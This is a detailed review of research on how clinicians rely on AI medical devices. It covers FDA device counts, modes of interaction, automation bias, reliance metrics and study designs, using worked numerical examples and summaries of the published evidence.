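# How clinicians interact with AI medical devices: what is known, what is not, and how to test safeguards before use

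## AI medical devices and the clinicians who use them

An AI medical device is software that uses machine learning for a medical purpose and is regulated as a medical device. Examples include software that finds tumours on scans or predicts which patients will deteriorate. Most of these devices produce an output, such as a mark on an image, a risk score, a warning or a draft, and a clinician decides what to do with it. Their safety therefore depends partly on how clinicians respond to both correct and incorrect outputs.

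Suppose a radiologist is working through a list of chest X-rays. One shows a small nodule partly hidden behind the collarbone, and the software wrongly displays "no suspicious findings". If the radiologist has already noticed the nodule and trusts that observation, the report mentions it, the patient gets a CT scan, and the software's error does no harm. If the radiologist reads the software's result first and then looks at the image for ten seconds instead of thirty, the patient may go home with a cancer that nobody has recorded. The software is equally accurate in both cases. Whether its error reaches the patient depends on the circumstances, including whether the radiologist saw the image or the output first, how often the device had been right before, how long the list was, and whether a colleague would review the X-ray. Researchers therefore judge the clinician-AI team, meaning the clinician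 and the device together, by the final decision.

### What counts as a device, and how many there are

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical device software, whether it works on its own or inside hardware such as a scanner. But the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists several kinds of health software that fall outside the legal definition of a device. These include administrative software and decision support that meets certain criteria, one of which is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption for decision support makes most sense if clinicians actually do this review.

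A device's intended purpose is the manufacturer's statement of which condition the product is for, in which patients, and at what point in their care. Its intended user is the kind of person the manufacturer expects to operate it or act on its output. Both matter because one algorithm can become two different devices. A program that detects bleeding on head scans might be sold as a sorting tool, which moves a suspicious scan up the radiologist's list, or as a diagnostic aid, which marks the bleed for the radiologist to assess. A trial with specialist radiologists provides little evidence about how an emergency physician would use the same mark at night with no radiologist in the building.

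The FDA last updated its list of authorised AI devices on 4 September 2026, according to its *CDRH New* (2026). Mesko, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on the list that month, and IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) gives the same total. The Congressional Research Service's figure of about 1,450, from early June, predates the last two updates. Growth is recent, with 18 of the devices dating from 2016 and 335 from 2025 by Mesko's count. The true total is probably higher, since FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* says the list is not comprehensive. The agency finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, so it can miss a device whose summary lacks them.

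Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the 1,614, or 76%, followed by cardiovascular medicine with 154 and neurology with 76. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) summarises an analysis of 1,430 earlier records, which found only nine devices in pathology, four in obstetrics and gynaecology and none in psychiatry. These labels refer to the FDA panel that reviewed the device, which may not match the user's specialty. In *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,016 authorisations and found that the most common function was quantitative image analysis, such as measuring the volume of a heart chamber, though its share had been falling. According to Mesko, as of September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

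### Five forms of interaction

Clinicians encounter AI output in different ways, and when they see it matters as much as what it contains. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, groups these interactions into three broad modes. A finer division into five modes distinguishes cases where the clinician forms a view before seeing the output from cases where the output comes first.

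| Form | Who acts first | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Output during review | Software and clinician together, with the output on screen while the clinician examines the case | The clinician |
| Second reader | The clinician, who reaches a judgement before seeing the output | The clinician, or a third reader if the two disagree |
| Triage | The software, which sorts the waiting cases | The software for the order, the clinician for each case |
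| Alert | The software, which interrupts when a patient's data cross a threshold | The clinician, once an alert arrives |
| Draft | The software, which produces a complete text, code or outline | The clinician, who corrects and signs it |

Output shown while the clinician reviews the data saves the most searching, but it also steers what the clinician looks at. Strong and colleagues describe an extreme example, in which software compressed about an hour of a newborn's brain recording into roughly five seconds of sound. Listeners could tell whether seizures were present about as accurately as experienced specialists who interpreted the full recording. However, a listener cannot recover anything the compression removed.

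Using AI software as a second reader protects the clinician's independent judgement, but it requires the clinician to do a full unaided reading first every time. In the studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, software for detecting bleeding inside the skull performed best as a second reader alongside radiologists. Many products let the user choose the order, though, so a radiologist in a hurry can open the software's result before reading the scan, which makes the software a first reader.

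An error by triage software can harm a patient before any clinician has made a decision. Stroke software, for example, looks for blocked arteries so that patients reach a specialist hospital sooner, and evaluators have judged it by how long patients wait at the first hospital before transfer. If the software misses a blockage, the scan may stay in its ordinary place in the queue, and even a correct reading by the radiologist may then come too late.

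Several studies in the same review reported that frequent false alarms add to clinicians' work. Missed alerts are also a problem because they leave the clinician with nothing to question. One hospital project on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, tracked deaths, how many alerts led to action, and how often staff started the treatment protocol. Counting the alerts that led to action helps identify neglected warnings, but it gives no information about patients for whom no alert fired.

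Correcting a software draft takes a different skill, closer to proofreading than to diagnosis. Strong and colleagues cite fieldwork in which specialists who assign billing codes to hospital records treated the software's codes as a "rough draft" and remained fully responsible for the result. Much of this software is administrative and so outside the FDA's remit, but clinicians do similar work when they correct software's outline of a tumour or an organ on a scan.

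How much a mistake matters also depends on what the output is for. An appointment letter and a chemotherapy order may need the same signature, but a mistake in the chemotherapy order could kill the patient. In August 2026 the FDA proposed ranking the risk of generative AI functions on two scales, according to the law firm Covington (2026). One is how far the software acts on its own rather than just informing the user, and the other is what happens if someone relies on an incorrect output.

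### How reliance goes wrong

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, as when a dermatologist accepts the label "benign" for a melanoma. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring output that is right. For example, after a week of false alarms, a ward doctor dismisses a correct sepsis alert and the antibiotics start six hours late. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right outputs and rejecting the wrong ones, which is hard because the clinician does not know in advance which are which.

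An invented example shows how the two failures trade off. On a yes-or-no question, a device is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a clinician working alone is right in 900. If the clinician accepts every answer, they over-rely on the device in all 50 cases where it is wrong, but still make half as many errors as they would alone. If they instead catch 40 of the device's 50 errors but overrule it in 60 cases where it was right, the team makes 70 errors, which is fewer than the clinician alone but more than the device alone. Complementarity, a team result better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone, would require fewer than 50 errors. A safeguard that only makes clinicians more suspicious can therefore leave patients worse off.

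Automation bias, the tendency to favour automated output over contrary evidence or one's own sound judgement, is one cause of over-reliance. An example is a radiologist who sees a faint fracture line but deletes the fracture from the report because the software has marked nothing. Over-reliance can also happen without bias, for instance when the image is ambiguous and the clinician reasonably accepts output that turns out to be wrong. Automation bias is therefore harder to establish than over-reliance, since an observer has to know what the clinician would have concluded without the software.

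The resulting mistakes come in two types. A commission error is doing something wrong because the AI advised it. For example, an electrocardiogram machine prints "atrial fibrillation" over a normal rhythm with a few extra beats, and the doctor prescribes a blood thinner the patient does not need. An omission error is missing something because the AI did not flag it, as with the nodule behind the collarbone. Omission errors are harder to notice later because they leave no false mark on the screen to question.

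Anchoring is a more general tendency for the first figure a person sees to pull later estimates towards it. Suppose a cardiologist would have estimated a heart's ejection fraction at 40%, but the software displays 55% and the cardiologist adjusts it down to 50% in the report. The cardiologist has neither accepted nor rejected the output, so counting how often clinicians agree with the software would miss the effect.

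Most of these ideas are older than medical AI. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automated aids in aircraft cockpits and described automation bias in terms of omission and commission errors. In a simulated flight task that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at monitoring than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to announce (omission errors) and followed its wrong recommendations even when other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted it (commission errors). Professional pilots also made both kinds of error in a simulator, and tended to remember warning signs that had never appeared.

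Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti found in 2003 that trainee doctors read electrocardiograms less accurately when the machine's printed interpretation was wrong. A year later, Alberdi and colleagues reported that breast screening readers missed more cancers when the software had not marked them. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, now applies this older work to clinical AI, which it says turns the clinician into the "final filter". It also describes automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system poorly, especially one that rarely fails. On that account, a device that makes fewer errors could also make clinicians more likely to miss each one.

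### Widespread use, little training, and the missing evidence

Clinicians already use many kinds of AI, but few have been trained to use it. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,007 US clinicians by the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America, released in November 2026. The survey found that 89% had used AI for work in the past year, but only 20% had ever had formal training on it, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Among primary care doctors, 78% had used AI to look up medications, 53% to review patients' test results or images, and 50% to write clinical notes.

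These figures cover AI in general. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a drug counts as a user even though no authorised device is involved, so 89% probably overstates the use of AI medical devices, perhaps by a lot. The American figure is also high by world standards. Rai's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* reports an Elsevier survey of 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries, of whom 49% used AI for work. But other American surveys agree on the main points. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that more than 80% of 1,692 physicians used AI professionally, and the association found that 92% wanted more education and training. In a smaller survey by the equipment maker Philips, which TechTarget's *AI adoption in healthcare moves faster than readiness* describes, 63% of 202 health professionals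 wanted help checking whether AI recommendations were accurate.

Patients rely on that check. In the companion West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 US adults, 56% were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could override them. Only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review.

It is hard to say what the training should contain, because most of the evidence concerns the software. Developers routinely measure a device's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. Among studies of clinicians working with AI, Strong and colleagues found that accuracy was the most common main outcome in diagnostic work, and that few studies examined whether clinicians' trust matched the device's reliability. There is even less evidence from ordinary care. In *1,357 AI medical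 devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of those devices to registered prospective trials, and only three to an evaluation of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search may have missed some trials, but it would have to have missed a great many to change the overall finding. Industry led 32 of the 34, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*, and their designs focused on accuracy.

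Device accuracy is routinely measured, but researchers know much less about how often a given kind of clinician, doing a given task in a given setting, accepts the output when it is wrong and rejects it when it is right. A chest radiologist in a quiet reading room and a junior doctor in a crowded emergency department could respond to the same mark in opposite ways, though the accuracy figure on the device's label would be the same for both.

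## Measuring how clinicians use AI output

To learn whether AI software helped a clinician, a researcher needs the clinician's first judgement, the AI output, the final judgement and reliable evidence of the correct answer. For example, a doctor sees no fracture on a wrist X-ray, but the software marks one. The doctor looks again and either changes the report or leaves it alone. A later CT scan might show whether there was a fracture. With these records for enough cases, the researcher can count how often clinicians accept wrong output and how often they reject correct output.

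### The decision table

In an invented example, clinicians judge 1,000 cases, each with a yes-or-no answer. The AI is right in 900 cases and wrong in 100, and clinicians working alone are right in 80% of each group. After seeing the AI's output, they correct 60% of their own errors when the AI is right and abandon 40% of their correct answers when it is wrong. They make no other changes. Researchers can fill in the same table for any study that records the clinician's first answer, the AI's output and the clinician's final answer.

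| First judgement | AI output | Final judgement | What happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Helpful change: the clinician corrects an error | 108 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The clinician keeps an error despite right output | 72 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful change: the clinician abandons a correct answer | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The clinician correctly overrules the AI | 48 |
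| Right | Right | Right | Both are right throughout | 720 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both are wrong throughout | 20 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The clinician drops a correct answer that the AI supported | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The clinician corrects an error that the AI shared | 0 |

The clinicians alone get 800 answers right. With the AI, they correct 108 of their errors but make 32 new ones, in patients they would have judged correctly without it, so the team gets 876 right. This is a net gain of 76 over the clinicians alone, but the AI alone gets 900 right.

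Researchers disagree about whether the 20 shared errors count as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe an older approach that includes them because the clinician accepted wrong output. A newer approach leaves them out because the clinician was already wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the general rule behind the newer approach, that nobody can infer reliance when the clinician's first judgement already agrees with the AI. The output may still have had an effect, for instance by persuading an unsure doctor not to ask a colleague. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, try to detect some of these effects from confidence ratings. They count it in the AI's favour when a clinician becomes more confident in a right answer that the AI supports.

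### Over-reliance and under-reliance rates

The same 1,000 cases produce quite different rates depending on what the researcher divides by.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance rate | Wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs | 52 ÷ 100 = 52% |
| Under-reliance rate | Right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs | 72 ÷ 900 = 8% |
| Harmful switch rate | Correct first judgements abandoned ÷ correct first judgements that met wrong output | 32 ÷ 80 = 40% |
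| Missed correction rate | Errors kept ÷ first errors that met right output | 72 ÷ 180 = 40% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ all first disagreements | 140 ÷ 260 = 54% |
| Agreement | Final judgements that match the AI ÷ all cases | 880 ÷ 1,000 = 88% |

The over-reliance rate of 52% is the chance that a clinician will miss a wrong output, which is what matters to a patient. The harmful switch rate of 40% is closer to the AI's own effect because it excludes cases where the clinician was wrong from the start. Raees and Papangelis list another formula for over-reliance, which divides the 32 harmful changes by all 260 disagreements and gives 12%. Two papers could therefore report over-reliance of 12% and 52% for identical behaviour. Many papers also report 100% minus each of the two 40% rates, under the names relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance, which are both 60%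 here.

Agreement with the AI is the easiest figure to collect and the least useful. The clinicians finish in agreement with the AI in 88% of cases, but they would have agreed with it in 74% without seeing it. In an experiment by Campagner and colleagues, 12 radiologists read knee MRI scans with a simulated AI, which barely influenced them. Final agreement was 71%, but agreement beyond chance was no higher after the radiologists saw the output than before.

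A single score for appropriate reliance has a similar weakness. If a researcher adds the right outputs accepted (828) to the wrong outputs rejected (48), the total of 876 only measures the team's accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why the two counts should be examined separately. Adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). The experiment gave no evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, although a reader might assume so from the overall score.

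### Improving on clinicians and beating the AI

A team of clinician and AI achieves complementarity only if it outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) calls this "human-AI synergy" and uses "human augmentation" for the weaker result, in which the team outperforms people working alone. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the analysis for generative AI, pooling 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the only 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the team performed about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person and the AI. The experiments cover many kinds of work besides medicine and their results vary widely, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular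 device.

What would lift the example team above 900? Its number of right answers is

800 + (180 × the share of errors corrected) − (80 × the share of correct answers abandoned).

Raising the correction rate by ten percentage points adds 18 right answers, while cutting the abandonment rate by ten points adds 8. If clinicians still abandoned 40% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, they would have to correct more than 73% of their errors to beat the AI. If they still corrected 60% of their errors, they would have to abandon fewer than 10% of those correct answers. Under-reliance loses more right answers in this example because the AI is right nine times out of ten, so clinicians have many more chances to benefit from it than to be misled.

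A safeguard that only makes clinicians more suspicious of the AI can reduce the number of cases the team gets right. By the same formula, if both rates fall by 20 points, the AI causes 16 new errors instead of 32, but the team's correct answers drop from 876 to 856.

If the AI were right in only 700 cases and clinicians kept their original habits, they would gain 84 right answers and lose 96, so the team would do worse than clinicians alone. The team would break even with an AI accuracy of about 73%.

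The example also assumes that clinicians are equally good at the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Often they are not, because a blurred scan, for example, is hard for both. If clinicians alone were right in only 40 of the AI's 100 failures, even perfect reliance would give 940 right answers instead of 980. Two devices with the same accuracy can therefore leave different amounts of room for complementarity. They can also differ in how well their stated confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), every AI was right 66% of the time, but teams gained more from those that separated them better.

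### Weight of advice

Clinicians often give a number instead of a yes or no, and then they can move part of the way towards the AI. The usual measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − first estimate).

For the cardiologist described earlier, who moved from 40% to 50% after seeing the software's 55%, it is 10 ÷ 15, or 0.67. A value of 0 means the cardiologist ignored the software and 1 means they adopted its figure outright. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would give 1.5.)

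*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with pathologists, describes cases where the measure is undefined or hard to interpret. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. It is negative when someone moves away from the advice and exceeds 1 when they overshoot it. Some researchers clip such values to 0 or 1, which can hide how strongly people reacted. Others use a version based on absolute distances, which always stays between 0 and 1 but doesn't show whether someone moved away from the advice, stopped short of it or overshot it. If the software advised 55%, a cardiologist who moved from 40% to 50% and one who moved from 40% to 70% would both score 0.67 on that version.

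Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people typically moved their answers about 30% of the way towards advice in general, and general practitioners estimating cancer risk moved theirs about 54% of the way towards an AI's advice. Neither figure measures whether they should have moved. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats appropriate reliance as a separate and harder measurement, which needs some cases where following the advice helps and some where it does not.

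### Sensitivity, specificity and the decision threshold

Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy as equal errors. Sensitivity and specificity measure the two separately, and researchers can calculate both for a clinician and device together, as they do for a device alone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer. Without AI, a radiologist finds 80 of the cancers (80% sensitivity) and clears 810 of the 900 healthy patients (90% specificity). With AI, the radiologist finds 90 cancers (90% sensitivity) and clears 720 healthy patients (80% specificity). Accuracy falls from 89% to 81% because there are 90 more false alarms, even though the radiologist finds 10 more cancers. Whether finding those cancers justifies the extra false alarms depends on what happens to patients after a false alarm.

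The figures may have changed only because the radiologist lowered their decision threshold, the level of suspicion at which a clinician acts. For example, the radiologist may have started recalling patients at 20% suspicion instead of 50%, without getting any better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Telling radiologists to recall more people could produce the same result without software.

Researchers separate the two explanations by asking radiologists for a suspicion score on every case, with and without AI, and plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. A change of threshold moves the radiologist along the same curve, whereas a real improvement in telling the two groups apart raises the curve. If sensitivity and specificity both go up, a threshold shift cannot be the whole explanation. If one goes up and the other goes down, researchers need the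 curves to determine whether a threshold shift explains the whole change.

The decision table needs the same split, with one table for patients with the disease and another for patients without it. Without the split, a researcher can't tell whether the 32 harmful changes in the example were cancers that the clinician had spotted and then dismissed, healthy patients sent for biopsy, or a mixture.

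### The technology dominance ratios

*AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) proposed measures of "technology dominance", the influence of an AI system on human decisions, for better or worse. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) used three of these measures to study doctors and medical students diagnosing middle-ear disease from photographs of eardrums. All three compare odds, the number of times something happened divided by the number of times it did not.

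| Ratio | Calculation | In the 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Technological impact | Odds of an error without AI ÷ odds of an error with AI | (200/800) ÷ (124/876) = 1.77 |
| Automation bias | Odds of abandoning a correct answer for wrong output ÷ odds of keeping one despite wrong output | (32/968) ÷ (48/952) = 0.66 |
| Detrimental algorithmic aversion | Odds of keeping an error despite right output ÷ odds of correcting one after right output | (72/928) ÷ (108/892) = 0.64 |

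An impact above 1 means fewer errors with AI. For the other two ratios, a value above 1 means the bad response was more common than the good one. The formulas reproduce the ear study's published overall values of 1.4, 1.2 and 0.94 when applied to its 5,439 pairs of judgements. However, participants were right 70% of the time with AI according to the counts, but 75% according to the study's text. The 75% figure would put the impact nearer 1.7.

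The cut-off of 1 is lenient. Clinicians in the invented example give up 40% of their correct answers when the AI is wrong, yet the automation bias ratio is only 0.66. Campagner and colleagues interpret anything below or close to 1 as no significant indication of automation bias. They also argue that the ratio is more precise than a simple rate because it uses every case in the study, which seems doubtful. The other 920 cases contain almost no information about how clinicians respond to wrong output, and dividing 32 by 48 gives 0.67, nearly the same as the ratio. The simple rate of 40% is easier to understand and harder to mistake for evidence that there is no problem.

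### What each study design can show

Many experiments show the case and the AI output together and record only the final answer. Comparing the team's accuracy when the AI was right with its accuracy when the AI was wrong combines the harm from wrong output with the benefit from right output. In the 1,000 cases, the team scored 92% when the AI was right and 48% when it was wrong, a gap of 44 points. Clinicians alone would have scored 80% in both groups, so right output raised accuracy by 12 points and wrong output lowered it by 32. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues made this kind of comparison, so its steep falls in accuracy may partly reflect the help that readers got from right output.

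A control group that reads the same cases without AI fixes much of this, because it supplies the missing 80%. But it gives only averages. If some clinicians improve on a set of cases while others get worse, the changes can cancel out, and the researcher cannot tell who changed their mind.

Asking every clinician for a first judgement solves that problem, but people behave differently once they have committed to an answer. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI output from the start, and the other had to record provisional findings first. The second group agreed with the AI output less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their findings after seeing that it differed. They also found the AI less useful. The study was small, took place at a single company, and found a minimal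 effect for life-threatening findings. But it suggests that forcing a first judgement makes experiments understate over-reliance and overstate under-reliance on products that show their output immediately. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed force a first judgement.

Some researchers separate the two readings instead. Rosbach and colleagues had pathologists estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images unaided, then again with AI two weeks later. The gap makes people less likely to defend an answer they have just given, but some of the changes will be ordinary inconsistency, since clinicians sometimes answer differently when they see the same image twice.

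The ear study, which repeated the images straight away in a new order, gives a rough idea of how inconsistent readers are. Participants who had been right switched to a wrong answer 9% of the time even when the AI supported their original diagnosis, and the AI can hardly have caused most of those switches. When the AI was wrong, they switched 54% of the time. Inconsistency therefore probably explains only part of the harm, though those images were also harder. A group that read every image twice without AI would have shown how much of the harm was due to inconsistency.

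Without an AI-only comparison, 876 right answers look like a success, because nobody learns that the software alone would have scored 900. For stored images, the comparison only requires running the software on the same cases and scoring it against the same reference diagnoses. The comparison is harder when the clinician controls what the software receives. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, point out that in live ultrasound the operator chooses the images supplied to the AI. There may be no meaningful "AI alone" in that setting, and they recommend comparing the whole course of care with and without the device.

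Little so far distinguishes how clinicians respond to AI from how they respond to advice in general. The clinicians in the example might have abandoned 32 correct judgements, or 50, if a senior colleague had suggested the same wrong answers. Measuring how much of the effect comes from the AI requires a comparison group that receives identical advice attributed to a human. The difference between 30% for advice in general and 54% for general practitioners using AI is not a substitute, because the people, tasks and quality of advice all differed. Without the comparison group, a study can show that clinicians over-rely on an AI device, but not that they favour its output because it is automated.

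### Stated trust and observed reliance

Clinicians' trust in a device, which is an attitude, can differ from their reliance on it, which is a behaviour. A doctor can distrust a sepsis alert and follow it anyway because ignoring it would require a written explanation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that people accept advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. A specialist can also think well of the software but overrule it on a case they know thoroughly.

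How much people say they rely on an AI is related to how often they follow its recommendations, but not closely enough for a questionnaire to replace observation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between the two, which means that people's ratings of their own reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI. Following recommendations more often is an improvement only if the recommendations are correct.

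Some studies label stated trust as behaviour. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, asked three physicians to rank three AI models' answers on 315 cases by how willing they would be to adopt them, and called the result "behavioral trust". No physician made a decision about a case with the AI's help. The researchers also counted ranking a wrong answer first as over-reliance. But physicians had to rank one answer first, so if all three were wrong, they would appear to over-rely on the AI whatever they thought of the answers.

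Other measures record what clinicians do while they work. Eye tracking can show whether a radiologist looked at the area behind the collarbone before the software's mark appeared, only afterwards, or never. This helps to explain omission errors, because failing to look at a nodule needs a different remedy from looking at it and dismissing it. Eye tracking cannot show what the radiologist concluded, since people can look straight at an abnormality without recognising it.

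Review time is much easier to collect but harder to interpret. A clinician who spends ten seconds on a scan may be careless or may have an easy case. In the veterinary experiment, the two groups spent similar amounts of time but agreed with the AI at different rates, so a researcher who measured only time would have missed the difference. In *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, Fischer and Schraffenberger conclude that no simple method yet exists for measuring how actively people think about a machine's advice. They propose a self-report scale, which would be useful but would share the weaknesses of other questionnaires.

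Software can also log whether a clinician accepts, changes or rejects each output. These logs are valuable if they come from real clinicians. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) ran 480,000 simulated decisions and found that a confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's suggestions by 23%. The simulated psychologists were programs following preset rules, so the figure is useful for testing an interface but provides no evidence about people.

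Edits to a draft, like review time, are an ambiguous measure of how carefully a clinician checked it, because a radiologist who signs a report unchanged may have checked every line or none. Edits are much more informative when the researcher knows where the mistakes are. For example, the researcher can plant a few errors in drafts for stored cases, then count how many the clinician removes and how many correct statements the clinician changes for the worse.

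## Which clinicians, tasks and settings have been studied

Most of the evidence on clinicians and AI comes from doctors making diagnoses in experiments, usually from images. Researchers know much less about nurses, treatment decisions and ordinary shifts on a ward.

In a 2026 review, Strong and colleagues searched broadly for studies of people and AI sharing a healthcare task, and found 140 from January 2015 to October 2025. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on effect modifiers, the factors that change how much AI advice helps or harms. It includes 45 of the 5,850 articles screened. Some studies may appear in both reviews, so the two counts can't simply be added.

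### Tasks, clinicians and settings

Strong and colleagues found 140 studies, 88 of which covered diagnosis. The rows below add up to 145 because some studies covered more than one task.

| Task | Studies | Positive | Neutral or mixed | Negative | Typical measures of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic interpretation | 88 | 75 | 11 | 2 | Accuracy, sensitivity |
| Treatment decisions and planning | 26 | 23 | 3 | 0 | Usefulness to clinicians, changed decisions, occasionally patient outcomes |
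| Screening and triage | 20 | 17 | 3 | 0 | Waiting times, reading times, detection rates |
| Administrative work | 11 | 9 | 1 | 1 | Clinicians' opinions, time saved |

Strong and colleagues counted 86 studies (87 in another passage) that compared clinicians working with and without AI, and 67 of them were about diagnosis. Only about 19 of the 52 studies on other tasks made this comparison, and researchers in that group relied more on interviews, surveys and observation. Only 36 of the 67 diagnostic comparisons also measured the AI alone. The other 31 could not have detected complementarity, where a clinician and AI together perform better than either alone.

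Of the 45 studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 42 included qualified doctors, 24 included doctors in training and only three included nurses. Ambulance staff and mental health professionals appeared in one study each. Forty-three of the studies were surveys or simulations, and only two took place in real clinics. In 12 studies, researchers simulated the AI and decided what advice it gave.

Simulating the AI lets researchers study more errors than they would see with a device that is wrong in 5% of cases. It also avoids planting a wrong cancer result in a real patient's record, which would be unethical. But a simulated AI may make different mistakes from a real one. If a real device fails mainly on blurred scans, a radiologist who uses it for a year may learn to distrust it on those scans, which a volunteer who sees 20 cases online can't do.

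Jackson and colleagues also required at least 30 participants, because they wanted results that would apply to clinicians outside each study. At the final stage, they excluded 222 articles for having too few participants, more than for any other reason. The knee MRI experiment described earlier, with 12 radiologists, would not have qualified. The rule probably excluded some studies of small specialties, where finding 30 willing experts is difficult.

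Evidence about clinicians working with AI can be scarce even in radiology, where researchers have studied the software heavily. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (2026) pooled 29 studies of software alone, seven of unaided readers and only three of readers using the software. Readers with AI found 88% of fractures and unaided readers found 83%, but the 95% confidence interval for unaided readers runs from 71% to 91%, so the true difference could be zero. For pigmented skin lesions, *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* (2026) had ten sets of results for clinicians and six for software, but only one study of the two together.

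### What "86% positive" means

Strong and colleagues classed the results of 121 of the 140 studies (86%) as positive. The researchers in each study chose their own measure of success, and each study counts once, whatever its size or quality. A survey in which ten doctors liked a transcription tool would count as much as a randomised trial with a thousand patients. A manufacturer would therefore be wrong to quote the figure as an 86% chance that a device will help patients.

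Harm can also go unnoticed when a result is positive. A reviewer would class the invented example of 1,000 cases as positive, even though the AI caused 32 new errors and would have done better by itself.

Strong and colleagues warn against treating the 86% as an estimate of effectiveness. They did not assess the studies' risk of bias, and they think the literature probably over-represents positive results. Researchers whose device made no difference may be slower to publish, and journals may be less willing to accept their papers.

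Few of the studies measured whether patients were better off. Only four of the 26 treatment studies defined success by patients' clinical outcomes, including asthma attacks, deaths from sepsis, deaths after a procedure on the heart's arteries, and complications of tumour surgery. Diagnostic studies usually stopped at the diagnosis, which left out whether patients benefited from it. For example, software might help a midwife identify more women with weak hearts, but the women gain little if they then wait six months for a heart scan.

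Of the 140 studies, 11 focused on implementation, meaning how a hospital brings a tool into routine use. Their findings about leadership, training and links to patient records may well be right, but they rest on much less evidence than the findings about accuracy.

### Few studies connect trust with correct output

Researchers measured trust in 57 of the 140 studies, mostly by asking clinicians about it. Forty-one used questionnaires or similar self-reports, and 19 used interviews or other qualitative methods. Seventeen recorded behaviour, such as how often clinicians overrode the AI. Only six measured calibration, which means checking whether clinicians trusted the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong. (Some studies used several methods.)

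Trust, confidence or willingness to use the AI rose in 28 of the 57 studies. However, Strong and colleagues concluded that the studies do not reliably show whether stated trust is higher or lower than actual reliance, or by how much.

The 45 studies of effect modifiers have a similar gap. Researchers measured clinicians' performance in 33, their attitudes in 20 and their actions in 18, but all three in only five. They usually measured actions as overall agreement with the AI or changes of mind. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that reported the over-reliance rate, which is how often clinicians agreed with the AI when it was wrong. Thirteen studies reported some results separately for right and wrong advice, so other researchers may be able to calculate the rate from their data.

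### Four commonly studied factors

Jackson and colleagues found only four factors that researchers had studied often: clinical expertise, explanations of the AI's output, whether the output was correct, and clinicians' attitudes to AI before they used it.

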